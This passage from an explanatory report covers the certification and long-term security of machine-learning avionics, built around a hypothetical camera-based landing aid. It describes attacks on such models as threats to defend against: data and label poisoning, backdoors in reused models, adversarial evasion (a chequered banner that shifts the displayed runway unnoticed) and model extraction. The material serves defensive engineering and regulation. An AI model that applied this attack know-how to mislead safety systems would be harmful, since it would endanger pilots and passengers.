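The United Kingdom left EASA at the end of 2020, so future EASA rules will not automatically apply to approvals by the UK's own Civil Aviation Authority. A British supplier still has to deal with EASA's AI requirements when it seeks European approval. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the general AI security guidelines that 18 countries issued in November 2023. These can help a company protect its training computers, but they do not set assurance levels or acceptable errors for aircraft.

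### The proposed controls compared

"Guidance" in the table means that a control has no legal force by itself, although EASA can apply it to a particular project. The last column shows whether the source sets a measurable criterion for success. Where the developer sets its own limit, the authority can still reject it as too weak.

| Threat | Proposed control | Source | Legal force | Test of success defined? |
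|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data or labels | Assess the risk, document controls and verify that they work | EASA, IS-01 to IS-03 | Guidance | No. STRIP is an example, without a pass mark. |
| Poisoning during design, production or operation | Assess the organisation's risks continuously | EASA, ORG-02 | Guidance, but Part-IS makes managing such risks binding | No |
| Backdoor in a reused model | Assess the reuse, check the model's functions and deactivate unused ones | EASA, RU-01 to RU-03 | Guidance | No |
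| Evasion | Test the trained and inference models in adverse conditions, including adversarial cases | EASA, LM-13 and IMP-10 | Guidance | The developer sets the limit. |
| Oracle attack and extraction | Include what an attacker could learn in the risk assessment | EASA, IS-01 | Guidance | No |
| Slowdown or malformed input | Consider denial of service in the organisation's risk assessment | EASA, ORG-02 | Guidance, but Part-IS makes managing such risks binding | No |
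| Tampering during conversion | Verify that conversion has not adversely altered the model's properties | EASA, IMP-04 and IMP-06 | Guidance | The developer defines the properties. |
| Bypassing the model | Add protection to the first certification standard | Aerospace Industries Association | Industry recommendation | No |
| Attack on the training environment | Add protection to the first certification standard | Aerospace Industries Association | Industry recommendation | No |

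## How can protection be kept up over decades of service?

A small aeroplane that receives the landing aid this year could still be flying in the 2050s. Its conventional avionics can stay safe that long with few changes, because wear and radiation do not adapt to the defences against them. Attackers often adapt within months, which is why EASA warns that a model's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. For example, error correction stopped the graphics-card attack in *GPUHammer* in 2025, but the attack in *GPUThor* succeeded despite error correction the following year. A security assessment completed in 2026 therefore covers only the attacks known at the time.

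### Duties after delivery

DO-326 and DO-356 cover security work until the aircraft is certified. EUROCAE's *Information Security Guidance for Continuing Airworthiness* (ED-204A/DO-355A, 2020) covers the rest of the aircraft's life, including decommissioning. It also covers ground support equipment, which should include the laptop that loads the landing aid's weights. The committee wrote it for large aeroplanes but lets others adapt it.

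DO-392, published in Europe as ED-206, gives guidance on managing security events. The SC-216 and WG-72 committees were revising it in December 2023, according to EASA's *SC-216 / WG-72 Joint Plenary & updates on Information Security Standards*. Binding duties in Europe come from Part-IS and from Part 21, the EU's rules for organisations that design and produce aircraft.

| Document | Main duties after delivery | Legal force |
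|---|---|---|
| DO-355A / ED-204A | Keep the aircraft and its ground support equipment secure. Stay responsible for work given to subcontractors. | Guidance |
| DO-392 / ED-206 | Assess security events, exchange data about them and report them. | Guidance |
| Part-IS | Detect security events, respond to them and report those that matter for safety. | Binding |
| Part 21 | Collect and investigate reports from service, and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions. | Binding |

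Part-IS does not apply to maintenance companies that work only on light aircraft under Europe's simplified maintenance rules. A company that loads the landing aid's model may therefore have no duty under Part-IS to look for tampering, although the developer does.

### Finding and reporting a weakness

Suppose that 400 aircraft carry the landing aid in 2038, and a researcher reports a weakness to the developer. A ten-metre-high chequered banner on a hangar wall beside the runway shifts the displayed runway by up to 12 pixels, and the validity flag shows no fault. With the camera described earlier, 12 pixels equals 0.36 degrees, so a pilot who followed the display would be about 13 metres too low at 2 km from the runway.

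The developer might also find the problem in flight records. EASA asks developers to identify which data the system must record in service (objective SA-02) and to set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking their design assumptions (SA-03). Suppose the display normally disagrees with the aircraft's satellite position by more than 0.3 degrees on one approach in 1,000, but does so on 4 of 50 approaches at one airport. If disagreements were independent, the chance of four or more would be about

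P ≈ C(50, 4) × 0.001⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

Here C(50, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 approaches out of 50. Even if the developer watched 1,000 airports, the chance of a coincidence this large at one of them would be only about 0.02%. Real disagreements tend to cluster, for example when the sun is low, so this result justifies an investigation but does not prove an attack. The check would also miss an attacker who used the banner only once.

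Someone also has to collect the records. For aircraft, EASA suggests that developers could meet SA-03 through certification maintenance requirements, tasks that operators must carry out at set intervals. Without such a requirement, the records might stay in a private owner's aircraft for years.

Once the developer knows about the banner, Part-IS requires it to notify the authority if the weakness may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. The developer must submit a report within 72 hours, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it, and a further report describing the corrective action. It should not wait to find out whether someone planted the weakness before reporting, because it will rarely know that within three days.

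### Judging the danger and restricting use

Under Part 21, the authority decides whether the condition is unsafe, what action is necessary and how soon. An attack has no failure rate that engineers could use to calculate a deadline, so the authority must consider how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness, how many aircraft carry the same model and whether a pilot would notice the error in time.

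The authority can then issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to aircraft owners. It could order them to switch off the landing aid until a repair is available. This would reduce safety only slightly, because the pilot can see the runway by day. The order should apply at every airport, not only the one where someone found a banner, because an attacker could hang another elsewhere. The directive should also warn that the display may mislead, but it should not describe the pattern, because some owners will be slow to comply.

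A repair may take many months. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), an organisation should agree deadlines for treating its security risks. If a delay affects a risk that could lead to an unsafe condition, the organisation should record the reason and send the updated plan to the authority. The head of the design organisation must approve the delay and can require temporary controls or closer monitoring in the meantime.

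### Why retraining is harder than a software patch

When programmers correct conventional software, they can concentrate their tests on the functions that depend on the changed lines. To correct the landing aid's model, the developer would probably add pictures of banners to the training data and retrain it. Since retraining can change almost every weight, the model's output for any picture may change, even if the picture contains no banner.

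Equal accuracy does not show that the old evidence still applies to the new model. Suppose the old and new models each get 99% of the same 10,000 test pictures right. Each fails on 100 pictures, but the new model could fail on up to 100 that the old one handled correctly. If most of those show the same airport, the repair has replaced old failures with new ones at that airport.

The developer therefore has to measure the new model's performance again. By the calculation used earlier for planted labelling errors, about 3,000 independent tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the new model fails on fewer than one picture in 1,000. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such tests. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are too similar to count as independent. Pictures that the developer used to design the repair cannot count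 either, because they no longer show how the model performs on unfamiliar scenes.

A developer that retrains a model can reuse its requirements, test equipment and test procedures, but not the old results. It has to redo any mathematical proof of robustness, because the proof depends on the model's weights. It also has to prune, quantise and convert the new model and repeat the tests on the target hardware. The new training run needs the same protection against poisoning as the original one.

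A change to ordinary software may be a better first repair. The landing aid could compare the runway's position in the picture with a stored airport position and the aircraft's satellite position, and raise the validity flag if they disagree by more than 0.2 degrees. The model's weights stay the same, so the existing evidence about it remains valid and the developer needs to test only the new check and its effect on the system. The model would still be vulnerable, and jamming the satellite signal would disable the check, but the check would limit the harm from the banner and many other misleading scenes.

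### Does a retrained model need new approval?

Under European rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. An approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself, while major changes normally go to the authority.

EASA wrote its guidance on this rule for conventional software. For level C code, the guidance treats a deep change, such as re-engineering a program for a new processor, as major. For levels A and B, it generally treats any code change as major, except a change to a parameter within a range the developer has already verified.

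Retraining a landing aid looks more like a deep change than a mere change of parameters, because nobody has verified all the combinations of weights that training could produce. The developer should therefore assume that the change is major unless EASA agrees otherwise, even if the rest of the program stays the same. Public decisions on how to classify a retrained model are hard to find.

Other fields have not fully settled the question either. ISO's *Medical devices* recognises that a model may need retraining after a period of use. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in service, it exempts changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial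 modifications in June 2026.

Aviation could borrow the idea of agreeing changes in advance. The authority and the landing aid's developer could settle the retraining procedure, the new test pictures and the pass marks at the first certification. The developer would still have to submit its results, but they would not have to negotiate the method during an emergency. Such an agreement would work for adding banners to the training data, but less well if the developer found a backdoor in its pretrained model and had to start again from another one.

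### Loading the repair into the fleet

After approval, mechanics have to load the new model into all 400 aircraft. If they did this at each aircraft's annual inspection, and the inspections were spread evenly over the year, half the fleet would still have the old model after six months. The directive can set an earlier deadline, but the developer will need to support both versions until the last aircraft has the new one.

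After an update fixes a weakness in a model, the old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker could load it again and restore the weakness. To prevent this, each unit can store the lowest version number it will accept and refuse anything older. This also stops a mechanic from returning to the old version if the new one has a serious fault. The developer would then have to sign the old model again with a higher version number, after the authority had agreed that the known weakness was less dangerous than the fault.

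### A ground tool that can be updated centrally

The conflict tool runs in only a few control centres, so its supplier could send a repaired model to all of them in one night. Testing is also easier, because the new version can run beside the old one on live traffic for several weeks without showing its warnings to controllers. Engineers can then study every pair of flights where the two versions disagree. Ordinary traffic contains no trigger and few attacks, so this test mostly reveals new accidental errors.

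Changes still need approval, even when they can be delivered quickly. An air traffic service provider must assess the safety of a change before using it, and the authority decides whether to review that assessment. According to EASA, the provider must also specify how it will monitor the changed system to confirm that the service still meets its safety criteria. The landing aid's developer has to persuade hundreds of owners to act, while the conflict tool's supplier has to convince a few organisations that already employ safety and security staff.

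Central updating also makes mistakes more harmful, since one faulty or malicious version could reach every centre at once. The supplier should update one centre first, at a quiet time, and wait before updating the others. It should keep the previous model ready so that the centre can switch back within minutes.

### Logs that separate an attack from an error

EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect and manage cyber threats, degraded performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For the landing aid, investigators need the picture the model received, its output and uncertainty, the validity flag and the aircraft's position. They also need the hashes of the weights and software, the results of memory checks, and a record of who loaded which version.

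With these records, an investigator can work through the possible causes:

1. Run the saved picture through a clean copy of the same model on the same type of hardware. If the answer differs from the logged one, something probably changed the weights, memory or code in the aircraft. The memory checks and loading records help to distinguish tampering from a failing chip.
2. If the answers match, compare the picture with earlier pictures of the same approach. A new banner suggests an attack on the input, while haze suggests an ordinary error.
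3. If nothing in the scene explains the error, look for training pictures that could have taught it, and find out who supplied and labelled them.

Even a complete log shows the cause more readily than the intention. Someone may have hung the banner to advertise a flying club.

Storing every picture would take a lot of space. A picture of 2,000 × 1,500 pixels at one byte per pixel occupies 3 MB, so a two-minute approach at ten pictures a second fills 3.6 GB. Keeping only the ten seconds around a suspicious event takes 300 MB. Ordinary photographic compression would save more space, but it discards fine detail, which could include the small pixel changes an attacker made.

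A draft ISO/IEC standard on logging in AI systems includes software errors and outliers among the events that trigger a recording. A careful attack may cause neither, so the landing aid should also save pictures when its output disagrees with the satellite position. The conflict tool should store radar tracks and broadcast positions separately, because once they are merged nobody can tell which source was false.

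EASA asks developers to protect the integrity of the data they collect, but an intruder who can alter a model may also be able to alter the log. The unit could include in each log entry the hash of the previous one, as in the ledger for training data, and sign the entries with a key in its security chip.

### Replacing keys and old cryptography

The developer may have to replace a signing key several times during an aircraft's life, because the key's certificate expires, someone steals the key or cryptographers find a faster way to break it. In a routine replacement, the developer signs the new public key with the old private key, and each unit accepts the new one. This fails after a theft because the thief can also sign a new key. The developer should therefore keep a separate recovery key offline and use it only to replace stolen keys.

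The public key for secure boot is harder to change than some other keys because it is stored in memory that cannot be rewritten. If a unit has only one such key and the developer has to abandon it, mechanics may have to replace the hardware. Manufacturers can avoid this by storing several keys in the unit at the factory, with a way to permanently disable each one.

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the methods in common use today. In 2024 NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist such computers, and proposed in a draft transition plan to disallow the older methods after 2035. A landing aid installed in 2026 could easily remain in service past that date. Its designers should leave room for the new signatures, which are typically a few thousand bytes long, compared with about 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

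Encrypted weights need attention earlier than signatures do. An attacker can copy an encrypted file now and wait for a way to decrypt it, so changing the encryption in 2040 would not protect a copy stolen in 2030. AES with a 256-bit key will probably remain safe. The method that delivers the key to each aircraft is likely to be weaker if it relies on RSA or elliptic curves.

### Suppliers that disappear and data worth keeping

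The labelling contractor, the publisher of the pretrained model and the landing aid's own developer could all have ceased to exist by 2050. A successor would need the training data and programs to retrain the model, and the signing key to release even a simple correction. The landing aid's buyers can require the developer to deposit the data, code, settings, software libraries and recovery arrangements with an independent company, which releases them if the developer closes. Someone should test the deposit by rebuilding the model from it, because a missing library may be impossible to find twenty years later.

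A successor would still need approval to take over the design and money to maintain it. EUROCAE notes that security measures may depend on commercial terms between design approval holders and operators, and recommends that the holders include them in their commercial offers. Before buying the equipment, an operator should therefore agree on how long security support will last and what it will cost.

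Training data matter to investigators as well as to a successor. If someone discovers a backdoor in 2040, investigators will want the original pictures, every version of the labels and the records linking them to people and accounts. Part-IS requires organisations to keep many of their security records for at least five years, and the EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation on high-risk systems for ten years. Both periods are shorter than the decades an aircraft may serve, and it is hard to find aviation guidance on how long to keep the training data.

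The landing aid's data is cheap to store because its 100,000 pictures, at 3 MB each, take up 300 GB, which fits on one small disk. The developer should keep at least two offline copies until the last aircraft stops using the model. It should also keep any poisoned pictures it finds as evidence, stored apart from the training data. The conflict tool's recordings are larger and may belong to air traffic service providers, so the tool's supplier needs their agreement to keep them.

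Even with the original data, a developer may be unable to repeat a training run exactly, because the same processors may no longer exist. The developer should therefore repeat the run as a check soon after training and keep the signed result.

### When skilled attackers are no longer scarce

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can hack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute found that newer models were ahead of its earlier trend.

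A developer that rated an attack unlikely because few people had the skill to carry it out should now reassess it. At the December 2025 rate of doubling every eight months, task length would grow about 23-fold during a three-year certification project (2^(36/8)), although nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. The change matters most for attacks that need only a network connection, such as breaking into the training environment or compromising a software library. An attacker still needs physical access to open an avionics unit, and a transmitter within range to send false radio signals. The developer should therefore take barriers to access into account but give little or no weight to an attacker's lack of skill, and repeat the assessment at least once a year.
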